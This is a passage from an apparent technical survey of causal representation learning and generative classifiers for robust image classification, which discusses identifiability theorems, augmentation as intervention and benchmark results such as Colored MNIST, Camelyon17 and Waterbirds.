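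Data from more than one environment can rule out the rotation. Suppose horn length varies more among cows in a second country, so that z₁ has variance 4 there while z₂ still has variance 1. Horn length and greenness are still independent, but the covariance of u₁ and u₂ is now (1 − 4)/2 = −1.5. If we assume the true factors are independent in every country, u₁ and u₂ can't be the true factors.

*Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2021) extended this idea to factors that depend on one another and to nonlinear rendering. Its method, iCaRL, assumes that different factor values always give different images, apart from independent noise. It also assumes that the distribution of the factors, given the label and the environment, belongs to the exponential family, a broad class of distributions. If k statistics describe this distribution, the theorem guarantees component-wise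 recovery from unlimited data with at least k + 1 suitably different combinations of label and environment.

After recovering the factors, iCaRL looks for the causes of the label. The label is a collider between its causes, so the method tests which pairs of factors become more dependent once the label is known. It then trains a classifier on the causes alone.

On Colored MNIST, iCaRL scored 68.8% in the test environment, compared with 62.8% for IRM, 10.5% for ERM and 71.4% for ERM on grayscale images. On VLCS, which combines four collections of photographs, iCaRL scored 81.8% and ERM 77.4%. The theorem can't explain the Colored MNIST result. Lu and colleagues used ten latent factors with at least two statistics each, or at least 20 statistics in total. The theorem therefore requires at least 21 combinations of class and environment, but two classes and two training environments provide only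 four.

Their simulation with known factors is also less encouraging than it looks. It uses the chain X1 → Y → X2, with Y equal to X1, and a random network turns X1 and X2 into ten observed numbers. When the noise in X2 was much larger than in training, the mean squared error was 28 for iCaRL, 150 for IRM and 221 for ERM. But Y has variance 1, so always predicting 0 would have given an error of about 1.

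### Using a missing arrow

Liu, Sun and colleagues prove in *Learning Causal Semantic Representation for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* that a single environment can be enough to recover the semantic factor s, which affects both the image and the label. Their graph has no arrow from the variation factor v to the label, which breaks the symmetry between s and v. In the cow example, a label that depends on horn length alone would depend on both u₁ and u₂ after the rotation, which the graph does not allow.

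The theorem recovers s as a block, up to an invertible transformation. The learned v may still contain information about s. Besides the missing arrow, the theorem makes several assumptions:

- The image is an invertible function of s and v plus independent noise, which must be either very small or of a suitable type, such as Gaussian.
- Different values of s give different label probabilities.
- The correlation between s and v is not perfect. If every desk were in an office and every bed in a bedroom, nobody could tell whether the labels described the furniture or the room.
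- The model fits the joint distribution of images and labels exactly.

With two classes, the condition on label probabilities means that s can contain no more information than the probability of "cow". If that probability is 1 for every normal-looking cow, the differences between their shapes can't be part of s. The theorem therefore recovers only what determines the label probabilities, which is much less than a full description of shape.

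If the model has recovered s, Liu and colleagues also bound its error in a new domain. To leading order, the bound is proportional to the fourth power of the noise level times a measure of how much the joint distribution of s and v has changed.

They tested their method on handwritten zeros and ones. In training, they shifted zeros left and ones right by about five pixels, with a standard deviation of one pixel. On unshifted digits, ordinary training scored 42.9% and their basic model 81.4%. The proof probably doesn't explain this large gain. The intuition behind the theorem is that mixing v into s makes predictions less accurate, but in this test position alone identifies the digit in all but about one in three million training images, so a model that used position would lose almost no accuracy. The gain may come from how the model is built or trained.

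### Using two views of the same scene

Two pictures that share some factors provide more direct evidence of which factors are which. *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) divides the factors into *content*, which is the same in both pictures, and *style*, which may differ. Style may depend on content. For example, white hares might tend to appear on snow.

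A network learns to give the two pictures in each pair similar outputs while spreading its outputs as widely as possible over all images. An output that depended on a style factor would differ within some pairs, so matching the outputs removes style. A constant output would also match, but spreading the outputs prevents this and preserves the content. The theorem guarantees block-wise recovery of content if the rendering is smooth and invertible, the number of content factors is known, every combination of factor values is possible, and every style factor changes in some of the pairs.

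In simulations with known factors, the learned representation explained at least 98% of the variation in content. It explained only 7% of the variation in style when the factors were independent, but 80% when style depended on content. In the second case content itself predicts style, so the higher figure does not mean that the method failed.

In practice, the second view usually comes from cropping the image or distorting its colours. Von Kügelgen and colleagues tested both methods on rendered scenes with seven kinds of object. The table shows how well the learned numbers predicted the object's class, measured by accuracy, and three other factors, measured by the share of variation explained.

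| Change between views | Object class | Object position | Spotlight position | Background hue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour distortion | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| Small crop | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Both | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.02 |

With small crops alone, the network matched the views by their background colour and learned nothing about the object's class, which could be predicted with an accuracy of only 0.14, the same as guessing among seven classes. Adding colour distortion removed this shortcut and made the class perfectly predictable. The position of the spotlight also remained predictable, so a classifier trained on these features could still learn, for example, that horses are usually lit from the left.

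The method therefore depends on someone choosing changes that affect only the unwanted factors, which is hard to do by altering pixels. When von Kügelgen and colleagues instead re-rendered the scene with different hues, class accuracy was 1.00, compared with 0.42 for colour distortion.

### Intervening on the factors

Intervening on one factor at a time also rules out the rotation. If a breeder lengthens every cow's horns by 1, the average of z₁ rises by 1 and the average of z₂ stays the same. In the rotated version, the average of u₁ rises by 0.71 and the average of u₂ falls by 0.71. An analyst who knows that only one factor changed can reject u₁ and u₂, even without knowing which factor it was.

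How well the factors can be recovered depends on the intervention. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) describes a result for observations that are linear combinations of factors with linear causal relations. In this setting, one hard intervention per factor, which cuts the factor off from its causes, is enough to recover the factors and, in the worst case, necessary. According to *Multi-Domain Empirical Bayes for Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations* (2026), this recovers the factors up to order and scale, while weaker interventions can leave each factor mixed with its direct causes. If the time of day affects the lighting, for example, the learned "lighting" may be partly time of day.

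A robot can perform such interventions on itself. *ROPES* (2025) uses a robot arm's movements to recover its joint angles from images, and reports accurate results in partly simulated experiments. With camera traps, nobody can control the animal, the weather and the vegetation separately.

### A test in a light tunnel

Most of these methods were first tested on artificial data that matched their assumptions. Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, used the light tunnel described earlier, whose five known factors were the brightness of red, green and blue lamps and the angles of two polarising filters. An ordinary network trained on the true values could recover all five from the camera images, so the images contained the information needed to identify them.

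Gamella and colleagues tested three methods, each on real data and on data from a noise-free simulator of the tunnel. One of them, Contrastive CRL, uses data from environments that each have an intervention on one factor, and they gave it 60,000 images. They scored it with the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which pairs each learned number with a true factor and averages the strength of the correlations. The MCC was 0.891 on simulated images but only 0.285 on real ones. The causal graph it inferred needed 2 corrections on simulated data and an average of 7.6 on real data. They attribute the difference to noise from the flickering lamps and the sensors, which the method's assumptions exclude.

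Even an MCC of 0.891 does not show that the method separated the factors. Suppose the true factors z₁ and z₂ are independent with equal variance, and a network learns 2z₁ + z₂ and z₁ + 2z₂. Each learned number mixes both factors, yet the MCC is 2/√5, or about 0.894. Correlated factors make the problem worse. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) found MCC scores of up to 0.97 for representations that mix correlated factors. It also found that another common metric, DCI disentanglement, can give a perfect score when nine of ten factors are missing.

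The other two methods also failed, but noise was not the main reason, because they did about equally badly on simulated data:

- **Multiview CRL** looks for factors shared by different measurements of the same scene. It recovered the lamp colours from the images and light sensors, but not the filter angles from the images and angle sensors, although those sensors measure the angles almost directly.
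- **CITRIS** uses sequences of images and a record of which factor someone changed at each step. On real data, the learned numbers assigned to each factor explained only 9% of its variation on average. On simulated data, they explained 12%.

Gamella and colleagues could not rule out that the network design or the amount of data caused these two failures. They had chosen the causal relations among the five factors themselves, so the experiment tests assumptions about how images arise, not about causal structure in nature. Still, these are poor results for such a simple system. A photograph of a cow has many more factors, and experimenters can't set them directly.

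Newer benchmarks are larger. *CausalVerse* (2025) has about 200,000 images and 300 million video frames, with 3 to 129 known factors, but its scenes are simulated.

### Pictures before and after an action

Other researchers try to recover only the change between two pictures. Alimisis and Diou (2025), in *Learning Robust Intervention Representations with Delta Embeddings*, train a network φ on pictures taken before and after an action such as opening a door. They represent the action by the difference

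δ = φ(after) − φ(before)

Anything that stays the same should cancel out, including the room, the lighting and most of the object. The training loss is lower when δ predicts the action, has few non-zero entries, and is similar when the same action affects different objects. This assumes that an action affects few factors and changes them in roughly the same way for every object.

The tests measure how accurately the network names the action. Each row compares their best version with the best of the earlier methods:

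| Test | Earlier methods | Delta embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| One simulated object, new pairings of action and object | 0.47 | 0.95 |
| One simulated object, unseen kinds of object | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Several simulated objects, unseen kinds | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| Real kitchens, unseen kinds | 0.27 | 0.34 |

The gains are large for single objects and small for realistic scenes. In real kitchens, accuracy was only 0.59 even for familiar kinds of object, and Alimisis and Diou acknowledge that this is too low for practical use.

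Most of the improvement seems to come from the subtraction. On unseen kinds of single objects, an earlier model with the same type of pretrained network scored 0.47. Delta embeddings trained only to predict the action scored 0.67, and the additional losses raised this to 0.75. Subtraction may also explain why "open" and "close" have exactly opposite representations. Swapping the two pictures reverses the sign of δ, so the representations could be opposite even if the network learned nothing about opposites.

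These results show that a useful prediction can become more robust without full recovery of the latent factors. Nobody compared the network's features with the true factors, so the results are not evidence that the network recovered them.

### Separating only stable from unstable factors

A classifier doesn't need to recover each stable factor separately. If horn length and leg length are both stable, a network can rotate them into two mixtures, because any rule based on the original lengths can be rewritten in terms of the mixtures. Only mixing a stable factor with an unstable one, such as greenness, causes harm. It is therefore enough to recover the stable factors as a block, separate from the unstable ones. *Towards Understanding Extrapolation* (2025) makes this argument for images outside the range of the training data, assuming that the factors that change do not affect the label.

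This goal is easier in one important respect, because it doesn't require interventions on every factor. *Should Bias be Eliminated?* (2025) uses labels and environments to separate the two groups, and treats a factor as stable if its distribution within each class is the same in every environment. The unstable factors are harder to recover. *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle* (2024) proves that, without further assumptions, a learner that has found the stable factors can't distinguish an unstable factor from a mixture of it with a stable one. This doesn't affect a classifier that uses only the stable factors, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to change the lighting in an image without changing the animal.

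The weaker goal still requires information beyond the images, because the rotation at the start of this section mixed a stable factor with an unstable one. Environments provide that information only if they differ in enough ways. In the earlier example with only two countries, the sum of the grass and brightness scores looked stable although neither score was. Paired pictures would make it easier to detect that the sum is unstable. If two pictures show the same cow with different amounts of grass and the same brightness, the sum differs between them, so a network trained to give both pictures the same output cannot use it.

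## Edited and generated images as interventions

Photographers rarely take two pictures of the same cow with different amounts of grass, but researchers can make such pairs by editing photographs or generating new ones. Turning the grass in a photograph brown changes the training set, which is all the classifier learns from, without changing the real pasture.

### Recolouring as an intervention on colour

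In Colored MNIST, colour depends on the label. If a program recolours every training digit at random, the new colours don't depend on anything, as if someone had replaced the equation for colour with a random draw. The edit imitates do(colour) and so cuts the arrow into colour.

Ilse, Tomczak and Forré (2020), in *Selecting Data Augmentation for Simulating Interventions*, state when an edit imitates an intervention. Let h_y be the factors that the label affects, such as shape, and h_d those that the domain affects, such as colour. Let f be the process that turns both into an image. The condition is

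edit(f(h_d, h_y)) = f(do(h_d), h_y)

To count as an intervention on a factor, an edit to a finished image must give the same result as changing that factor in the scene and then taking the picture. The edit must therefore leave h_y unchanged. Rotating a scanned digit by 30° meets this condition, because turning the paper before scanning gives the same image. Painting the grass brown in a photograph of a cow nearly meets it, but the cow's belly may still show some green light reflected from the original grass.

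The edits must also cover the values found in the images the classifier will be used on. Hue is an angle on a colour circle, with red at 0° and green at 120°. Adding a random angle from the whole circle makes every hue equally likely in both classes. Adding a random angle between −30° and 30° also changes only colour, but the red digits stay reddish and the green ones greenish, so colour predicts the label as well as before.

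Most factors are not circular like hue, so adding random noise to them weakens the arrow without removing it. In the chain X1 → Y → X2, adding noise to the symptom X2 lowers its weight in an ordinary regression, as shifts between training hospitals do. Random edits can therefore compensate for training environments that are too similar.

### Choosing the edits

Ilse and colleagues also propose a way to choose edits automatically. For each of ten edits, such as changing the hue, rotating or flipping, they train a network to identify the domain of the edited images. They keep the edit that makes the domain hardest to identify, plus any that make it about as hard. The table gives accuracy in new domains.

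| Dataset | No edits | Selected edits | All ten edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated digits | 85.7% | 95.9% (rotation) | 70.5% |
| Colored MNIST | 17.1% | 74.1% (hue, moving the digit) | 65.4% |
| PACS | 67.1% | 74.9% (brightness, contrast, saturation, hue) | 58.8% |

The Colored MNIST result is close to the 75% maximum and better than IRM's 66.9%. But someone had already put hue on the list, and the training data gave the method little information for selecting from it. The two training domains differ only in how often colour agrees with shape, which is 65% of the time in one and 70% in the other. Even the best possible domain classifier would be right only 52.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This may be why the method also selected moving the digit, which is unrelated to the difference between the domains.

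The last column shows the effect of damaging h_y. On PACS, random rotation alone caused a drastic drop in accuracy, although a rotated image of a horse should still be labeled "horse". Ilse and colleagues suggest that the network normally uses the fact that animals and people are upright. An edit can therefore leave the correct label unchanged and still remove evidence that the classifier needs.

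Imperfect edits can help. In a simulation with five features affected by the domain and five by the label, adding noise to some of the label's features raised the error. But the error was still lower than with no edits, as long as at least three of the domain's features also received noise.

### Composing images from separate parts

A simple formula can change the hue of an image, but replacing a background requires a model of what backgrounds look like. Sauer and Geiger (2021), in *Counterfactual Generative Networks*, build a generator with a separate mechanism for each factor:

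1. The shape mechanism produces a mask m, which is close to 1 where the object is and close to 0 elsewhere.
2. The texture mechanism fills the whole frame with the object's surface, f.
3. The background mechanism produces a scene without the object, b.
4. A fixed formula combines them pixel by pixel: image = m × f + (1 − m) × b.

Each mechanism receives a class label. During training on photographs, all three receive the same label, and the combined image must match one from BigGAN, an existing network that generates photographs of a given class. Further loss terms keep the mechanisms' roles separate by requiring the mask to cover between 10% and 90% of the image, the texture to resemble a grid of patches cut from the object, and the background to contain nothing that stands out as an object.

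After training, each mechanism receives its own random label, so the generator can produce an ostrich shape with a strawberry texture in an underwater scene. A classifier that must predict the shape label gains nothing from texture or background, since both are random. Images alone cannot identify these factors, as the rotation example showed. Here the additional information comes from the fixed formula, the loss terms and networks that other researchers had trained.

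Sauer and Geiger first tested the method on digits. In training, each of the ten digits had its own colour, its own pair of digit and background colours, or its own pair of textures. In the test, colours and textures were random, and random guessing would score 10%.

| Training method | Colour | Colour and background | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images only | 35.9% | 10.3% | 10.1% |
| Plus images from an ordinary generator | 40.7% | 10.8% | 10.4% |
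| IRM, two environments | 59.8% | 67.7% | 11.3% |
| Plus recombined images | 95.1% | 89.0% | 85.7% |

The comparison with IRM is not quite fair, because Sauer and Geiger specified shape as the feature to use, whereas IRM had to find it. With five environments, IRM reached 78.9% on the second task and 76.8% on the third.

They then trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, using equal numbers of real and recombined images. When shape and texture indicated different classes, an ordinary network followed shape in 21% of its decisions, compared with 55% for the part of the new classifier trained on shape. Overall accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 76.1% to 74.0%.

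A further test placed objects from nine broad classes on backgrounds from either the same class or a random one. The ordinary network scored 86.2% on matching backgrounds and 78.9% on random ones, a gap of 7.3 points. Sauer and Geiger's classifier reduced the gap to 3.3 points, but mostly by losing accuracy on matching backgrounds. It scored 83.4% on matching backgrounds and 80.1% on random ones, the latter only 1.2 points better than the ordinary network.

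### Steering an existing generator

In *Generative Interventions for Causal Learning*, Mao, Cha and colleagues (2020) create training images by adjusting an existing generator, BigGAN. Ordinary samples from it would not remove a shortcut, because a generator trained on cows in pastures mostly produces cows in pastures. They therefore find the directions in one of its internal layers along which images vary most. Moving along one of these directions tends to change the viewpoint or background in the same way for every class. For each new training image, they choose a class and move a random distance along one of the 60 strongest directions.

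The distances have the same distribution for every class, so they contain no information about the label, but the starting points still do, as with the small changes of hue. Mao and colleagues claim only that the method reduces the bias.

The classifiers were trained on ImageNet and tested on ObjectNet, whose photographs show objects against unusual backgrounds and from unusual angles. All the classifiers in the table were also trained on randomly rotated and recoloured images.

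| Training images | ResNet-18 (smaller network) | ResNet-152 (larger network) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet only | 24.4% | 37.4% |
| Plus ordinary BigGAN samples | 23.7% | 36.4% |
| Plus steered samples | 25.7% | 39.2% |
| Plus steered samples and their style transferred to real photographs | 27.0% | 39.4% |

The paper's headline gain of over nine points on ObjectNet comes from comparing 39.4% with a published result of 30.0% for a network trained without the extra rotation and recolouring. Against a network trained with the same edits, the gain is two points. Even in that comparison, the larger network trained for longer when it used generated images. The smaller networks all trained for the same length of time, so their gain of 2.6 points is better evidence that generated images help.

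ResNet-18's error on ImageNet-C, which adds noise, blur, fog and other corruptions to photographs, fell from 87.2 to 74.7 on a scale where an older network scores 100. The error fell most for noise and pixelation, and by only 2.5 for fog. Controlling the viewpoint or background should not help much with pixelation, so part of the benefit probably comes from training on images of varied quality rather than from removing a shortcut.

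Mao and colleagues derive bounds on the causal effect P(label | do(image)) and choose the settings that make these bounds tightest. The gap between the bounds is 1 − P(image | intervention), which is large because any particular photograph is very improbable. Their best setting has a log-likelihood of −5.162, a probability of about 0.006, so the bounds are still 0.994 apart and rule out almost nothing. Accuracy did rise with the likelihood, so the likelihood may still be a useful guide for choosing settings.

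### Learning how domains differ

A generator can also learn which edits to make from differences between the training domains. Robey, Pappas and Hassani (2021), in *Model-Based Domain Generalization*, assume the graph

underlying image → observed image ← environment

in which the label depends on the underlying image and not on the environment. For tissue slides, the underlying image is the arrangement of cells, and each hospital adds its own staining and colours. A function G(x, e) describes how an underlying image x looks in environment e. The classifier should give the same answer everywhere:

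f(x) = f(G(x, e)) for every environment e

Robey and colleagues approximate G with a network that splits an image into its content and a code for its environment. Replacing the code with a random one gives a new version of the image. During training, they penalize differences between the classifier's predictions for the original and new images. They increase the penalty whenever the difference exceeds a set margin and reduce it otherwise.

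On Camelyon17, this raised accuracy at a new hospital from 73.3% to 94.8%. The assumed graph fits this problem well because staining varies between hospitals but doesn't change whether there is a tumour. On the FMoW satellite images, accuracy rose only from 51.3% to 52.3%, and on PACS from 83.0% to 85.6%.

Colored MNIST violates the assumption because the label affects the colour directly. The method still scored 63.5% with colours reversed, compared with 10.0% for ERM, because the learned edits turned red digits green and the penalty made the classifier ignore the change. When Robey and colleagues dropped the penalty and used the edited digits only as extra training data, the score was 22.5%. Ilse and colleagues used random hue changes in the same way and scored 74.1%. The learned edits therefore probably recoloured the digits less thoroughly, though the two teams also chose their settings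 differently.

### Using a small share of interventional data

Edits and experiments can be expensive, so a method that needs only a few would be useful. *Incorporating Interventional Independence Improves Robustness against Interventional Distribution Shift* (Sreekumar and Boddeti, 2025) considers a variable A that causes B, where both affect the input. For example, pneumonia can cause fluid around the lungs. A network may then use the fluid to predict pneumonia, which fails when the fluid has another cause.

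If someone sets B at random, A and B become independent, so the features the network uses for A and B should be independent too. The RepLIn method penalizes dependence between the two sets of features, but only on the interventional examples. A second loss term keeps each set informative about its own variable. Unlike CACM, RepLIn doesn't require anyone to work out whether to condition on the label, because random assignment guarantees independence.

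The main test uses artificial points arranged in the shape of a windmill, where A determines the blade and B the distance from the centre. B always equals A in the ordinary data. If 400 of 40,000 examples are interventional, A and B still agree in 99.5% of the training set, so learning the curved shape of the blades would barely improve ERM's training accuracy. The table shows how accurately each method predicts A after an intervention on B. "Resampled" means training uses interventional examples as often as ordinary ones.

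| Interventional share | ERM | ERM, resampled | RepLIn, resampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 76.9% | 73.7% | 88.5% |
| 10% | 62.8% | 73.6% | 87.9% |
| 5% | 59.5% | 71.0% | 86.4% |
| 1% | 60.2% | 70.2% | 78.4% |

In a larger graph with five variables, a small share of interventional examples was not enough. When half of the examples were interventional, RepLIn raised accuracy for one variable from 79.7% to 95.4%. At 30% the gain was 2.6 points, and at 10% RepLIn did slightly worse than resampled ERM.

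Sreekumar and Boddeti also report a smaller relative drop in accuracy, by 4–7%, when predicting whether people in photographs are smiling. The "interventional" examples were existing, unedited photographs selected so that smiling and gender were unrelated, which requires labels for both. The researchers suggest using generative models to produce the examples where interventions are impractical.

### Edits that expose the classifier's shortcuts

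A classifier's answers can help to find a shortcut that nobody has identified. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes editing an image as little as possible until the classifier changes its answer, then looking at what changed in the image. If the changed feature has no causal connection to the class, the classifier may be using a shortcut. The edit has to be visible and meaningful, because imperceptible pixel noise can also change the answer without revealing anything about the features the classifier uses.

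Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, turn this into a training method. They edit images with a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise:

1. Take a training image and edit it until the classifier switches to another class.
2. Ask a "teacher", which can be a person or a program, whether the edit changed the feature that defines the class.
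3. If it did not, add the edited image to the training set with its original label.
4. Retrain the classifier and repeat.

Suppose most smiling faces in a dataset carry a copyright tag. The editor may remove the tag instead of the smile. The teacher still labels the edited picture as smiling, so it becomes a training example of a smile without a tag.

The table gives the average accuracy over the four combinations of class and shortcut, so a classifier that relies entirely on the shortcut scores 50%. The first four datasets had 1,000 training images each and a strong spurious correlation.

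| Class feature and shortcut | Original | Undirected diffusion edits | Best other method | Bender and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square; brightness of the background | 51.1% | 54.9% | 78.6% | 94.5% |
| Smile; copyright tag | 51.3% | 63.1% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
| Blond hair; gender | 72.7% | 72.7% | 77.5% | 79.1% |
| Tumour; hospital | 55.3% | 55.3% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
| Cell layers in an ovarian follicle; its size | 65.9% | 65.9% | 79.8% | 83.9% |

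The follicle images come from toxicity tests on rats, and their shortcut, follicle size, arose naturally. Size alone would identify the type of 82% of the follicles in the dataset, so a classifier could have high ordinary accuracy even if it ignored the cells. In the tests with squares and copyright tags, the method also worked when the training set contained no counterexamples. Methods that give more weight to rare groups cannot work in that case, because there are no rare examples to weight.

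Undirected diffusion edits, which are not based on the classifier's mistakes, made no difference on three of the five datasets. When the teacher answered at random, many edited images had the wrong label and the classifier did no better than guessing. The improvement therefore depends on the teacher giving correct answers. In most experiments, the teacher was a network trained on data without the artificial shortcut, and a real user would not have such data. The competing methods received perfect labels for the shortcut, which is also unrealistic. Human teachers improved the classifier too, but Bender and colleagues tested them only on the squares, with a weaker correlation.

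### When the edits are misleading

A generator can learn the same spurious correlation as the classifier. Sauer and Geiger found that a variational autoencoder trained only on red zeros could not generate a green one. Larger models have a similar weakness. *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025) argues that a text prompt does not specify which factors cause which, so an image editor relies on correlations from its training data, and even minor edits can produce spurious changes. An editor asked to turn a cow into a camel might also turn the grass into sand. Adding such pictures to the training set would strengthen the classifier's reliance on the background.

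The choice of editor made a large difference in the experiments by Bender and colleagues. Two older diffusion editors left accuracy on the squares at 51.1%, and none of the three they tried helped with the tumour images. They attribute this partly to editors that tend to change features covering few pixels and so would miss a shortcut in a large background.

Edits can also miss a factor. Ilse and colleagues acknowledge that in real applications it is usually impossible to check whether the edits cover everything the domain affects. Learning the edits from data only partly solves this. A model trained on slides from three hospitals can imitate their staining but may never produce the colours of a fourth. BigGAN's strongest directions are unlabelled, so any of them might change the object along with the background.

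Finally, edited images may look artificial. Sauer and Geiger's recombined photographs scored worse than BigGAN's images on a standard measure of image quality (130 against 203). For small objects, such as a distant bird, the "texture" still contained patches of sky. Such flaws become a new shortcut if they correlate with a class. If a team pastes cows onto sand but leaves the camel photographs unedited, a classifier can recognize cows by the visible seams. Editing both classes at the same rate prevents this.

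Balanced editing does not prevent a classifier from learning one rule for images that look generated and another for images that look real. It could use shape in the generated images and grass in the real ones, and still do well on a training set that mixes both. This may partly explain why Sauer and Geiger's classifier still had a 3.3-point accuracy gap between matching and random backgrounds. They attribute some of the gap to the remaining difference between generated and real images. A network trained only on objects with random backgrounds had a gap of 0.2 points, but its accuracy on ordinary pictures was 73.3%, compared with 94.2% for theirs.

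## Classifiers that model how the image is produced

The generators described so far only supplied training pictures for an ordinary classifier, but a generative model can also classify images itself. Such a *generative classifier* learns P(image | label), the distribution of images in each class, and then applies Bayes' rule to find P(label | image). An ordinary, *discriminative* classifier learns P(label | image) directly. Suppose a generative model gives a photograph a log-likelihood of −3,000 under the label "cow" and −3,006 under "camel". If the two animals are equally common, the odds that the photograph shows a cow are e⁶, or about 400 to 1.

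Schölkopf and colleagues advised this approach for anticausal problems because, as explained earlier, P(image | label) should stay the same under label shift.

### Searching for the cause

Kilbertus, Parascandolo and Schölkopf (2018), in *Generalization in anti-causal learning*, give another reason to model the causal direction: a simple mechanism can have an inverse that is hard to compute or very sensitive to error. Multiplying two primes is easy, but nobody knows a fast way to recover them from a large product on a conventional computer. The function x + sin x is smooth, but near x = π an error of 0.001 in its value shifts the inferred x by about 0.18. A network trained to predict causes directly from effects may therefore fit its training data well and fail outside it.

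Kilbertus and colleagues recommend classifying an image by searching for its cause and checking that cause against a causal model. To classify a picture of a cat, a program could render objects from a large library, at every angle, until one rendering reproduced the picture. An ordinary network could suggest which objects to try first. They prove that if the causal model is known exactly and there are finitely many possible causes, an exhaustive search either finds a cause of the image or establishes that there is none. They conclude that adversarial examples, images altered to mislead a classifier, cannot fool such a procedure.

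This guarantee is weaker than it sounds. A photograph with one altered pixel may match no rendering exactly, so requiring an exact match would leave most real photographs unclassified. If the procedure accepts approximate matches, an attacker can look for an image that approximately matches the wrong class. The guarantee also holds only if no image could have come from two classes, but some images could be either a 3 or a 5.

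Kilbertus and colleagues acknowledge that anticausal prediction often works well without any search. Recognizing a digit does not require recovering everything in the writer's brain that produced it, and test images usually resemble the training images. Their argument is about test images that do not resemble the training images.

### Deep CAMA

Zhang, Zhang and Li (2020), in *A Causal View on Robustness of Neural Networks*, built a generative classifier around an explicit causal graph. In Deep CAMA, three variables cause the image X:

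- Y, the label, such as the digit.
- M, factors that someone could manipulate, such as the digit's position.
- Z, all other factors, such as handwriting style.

The model treats the three causes as independent:

p(x, y, z, m) = p(y) p(z) p(m) p(x | y, z, m)

Y might affect M in the training data. Zhang, Zhang and Li leave out the arrow from Y to M because they want to predict what happens when someone intervenes on M, and an intervention would remove that arrow.

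They treat clean training images as the result of do(M = 0), so for MNIST, 0 stands for a centred digit. Training should maximize log p(x, y | do(m = 0)), but calculating this would require averaging over every possible handwriting style. As in other variational autoencoders, an encoder network q proposes likely styles for each image, and training maximizes a lower bound:

E_q[log p(x | y, z, m = 0) + log p(y) + log p(z) − log q(z | x, y, m = 0)]

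The first term rewards accurate reconstruction of the image. The last two penalize styles that are improbable under p(z) or that q specifies too precisely. If the training set also contains manipulated images, a second encoder estimates m for them. This requires labels showing which images are manipulated, but not how they were manipulated.

At test time, the model works as follows:

1. It estimates m from the image.
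2. For each possible label, it estimates the style z that would best fit the image.
3. It calculates how probable the image is under each label and applies Bayes' rule.

The model can also adapt to unlabelled test images through *fine-tuning*, which makes those images more probable under the model, summed over all labels, while continuing to train it on the original data. Fine-tuning changes only the parts of the network that deal with M, since an intervention on M should not affect how the digit (Y) and handwriting style (Z) produce an image.

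Fine-tuning seems to be essential, because the objective for clean images sets m to 0 and so never trains the encoder that estimates m. Without fine-tuning, Deep CAMA did only slightly better than an ordinary network on vertically shifted digits. With fine-tuning it did much better, even when only 1% of the shifted test images were used. Training an ordinary network on shifts in one direction sometimes made it worse at shifts in the other, but fine-tuning Deep CAMA did not have this effect.

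Zhang, Zhang and Li also tested two adversarial attacks, which make small changes to an image to increase a particular classifier's error. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does this in one step and projected gradient descent (PGD) in many. Deep CAMA was much more accurate than the ordinary network on attacked digits, and fine-tuning added 20 to 40 percentage points. For photographs, they used only two classes, aeroplanes and frogs, because generative classifiers of this type scored below 50% on the full ten-class CIFAR-10 dataset. An ordinary network was more accurate on unattacked photographs (95.60% versus 88.85%), but Deep CAMA was more accurate under attack.

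In the reviews that NeurIPS published with the paper (2020), one reviewer considered the do-notation unnecessary and the model essentially a conditional variational autoencoder with its latent variables split in two. The reviewer is right about the notation, because M has no causes in the model and so do(M = 0) and conditioning on M = 0 give the same distribution. Reviewers also objected to the small datasets and weak baseline, and one described the adversarial robustness as far from that of the best defences.

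In response, the researchers compared Deep CAMA with two other latent-variable classifiers, which did about as well on vertical shifts but much worse under PGD attacks. The reviewer also recommended fine-tuning the competing models, which would make the test fairer because only Deep CAMA could learn from the test images.

An experiment with artificial tabular data gives better evidence that the graph matters. When Zhang, Zhang and Li deliberately misplaced some variables in the graph, Deep CAMA became less robust, though it still beat an ordinary network if the mistakes were few.

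### Diffusion classifiers on five benchmarks

Modern generators are much better than those available in 2020. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, use a diffusion model to classify images. They add random noise to an image, have the network predict that noise once for each possible label, and choose the label with the smallest average error. For text, they train a language model on examples that each begin with a class marker, then choose the marker that makes the text most probable.

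They compared these models with ERM and three methods for reducing reliance on spurious features, none of which received labels for those features. They chose all settings by accuracy on data like the training set. CelebA contains portraits labelled blond or not blond, with few blond men, and CivilComments contains online comments labelled toxic or not. "Shifted" means a new hospital for Camelyon17 and the worst-performing group for the other datasets.

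| Dataset | ERM, familiar data | Generative, familiar data | ERM, shifted | Best other method, shifted | Generative, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% | 96.8% | 32.2% | 32.9% | 79.4% |
| CelebA | 92.4% | 91.2% | 50.5% | 68.9% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon17 | 95.2% | 98.3% | 78.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW | 51.1% | 62.8% | 27.5% | 31.8% | 35.8% |
| CivilComments | 90.6% | 79.8% | 53.3% | 58.1% | 61.4% |

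The generative classifier had the highest accuracy under all five shifts, but the margin ranged from 0.5 points on CelebA to 46.5 on Waterbirds. On CivilComments, the gain came with a loss of almost 11 points on familiar data.

The Waterbirds margin is probably inflated. Li and colleagues trained every classifier from scratch, but their diffusion model worked on images compressed by a network that other researchers had pretrained. When they replaced that network with a simple linear compression, the Waterbirds score fell to 61.7%, still far above ERM's 32.2%. On Camelyon17, the same change raised accuracy to 93.8%, so pretraining cannot explain the results as a whole.

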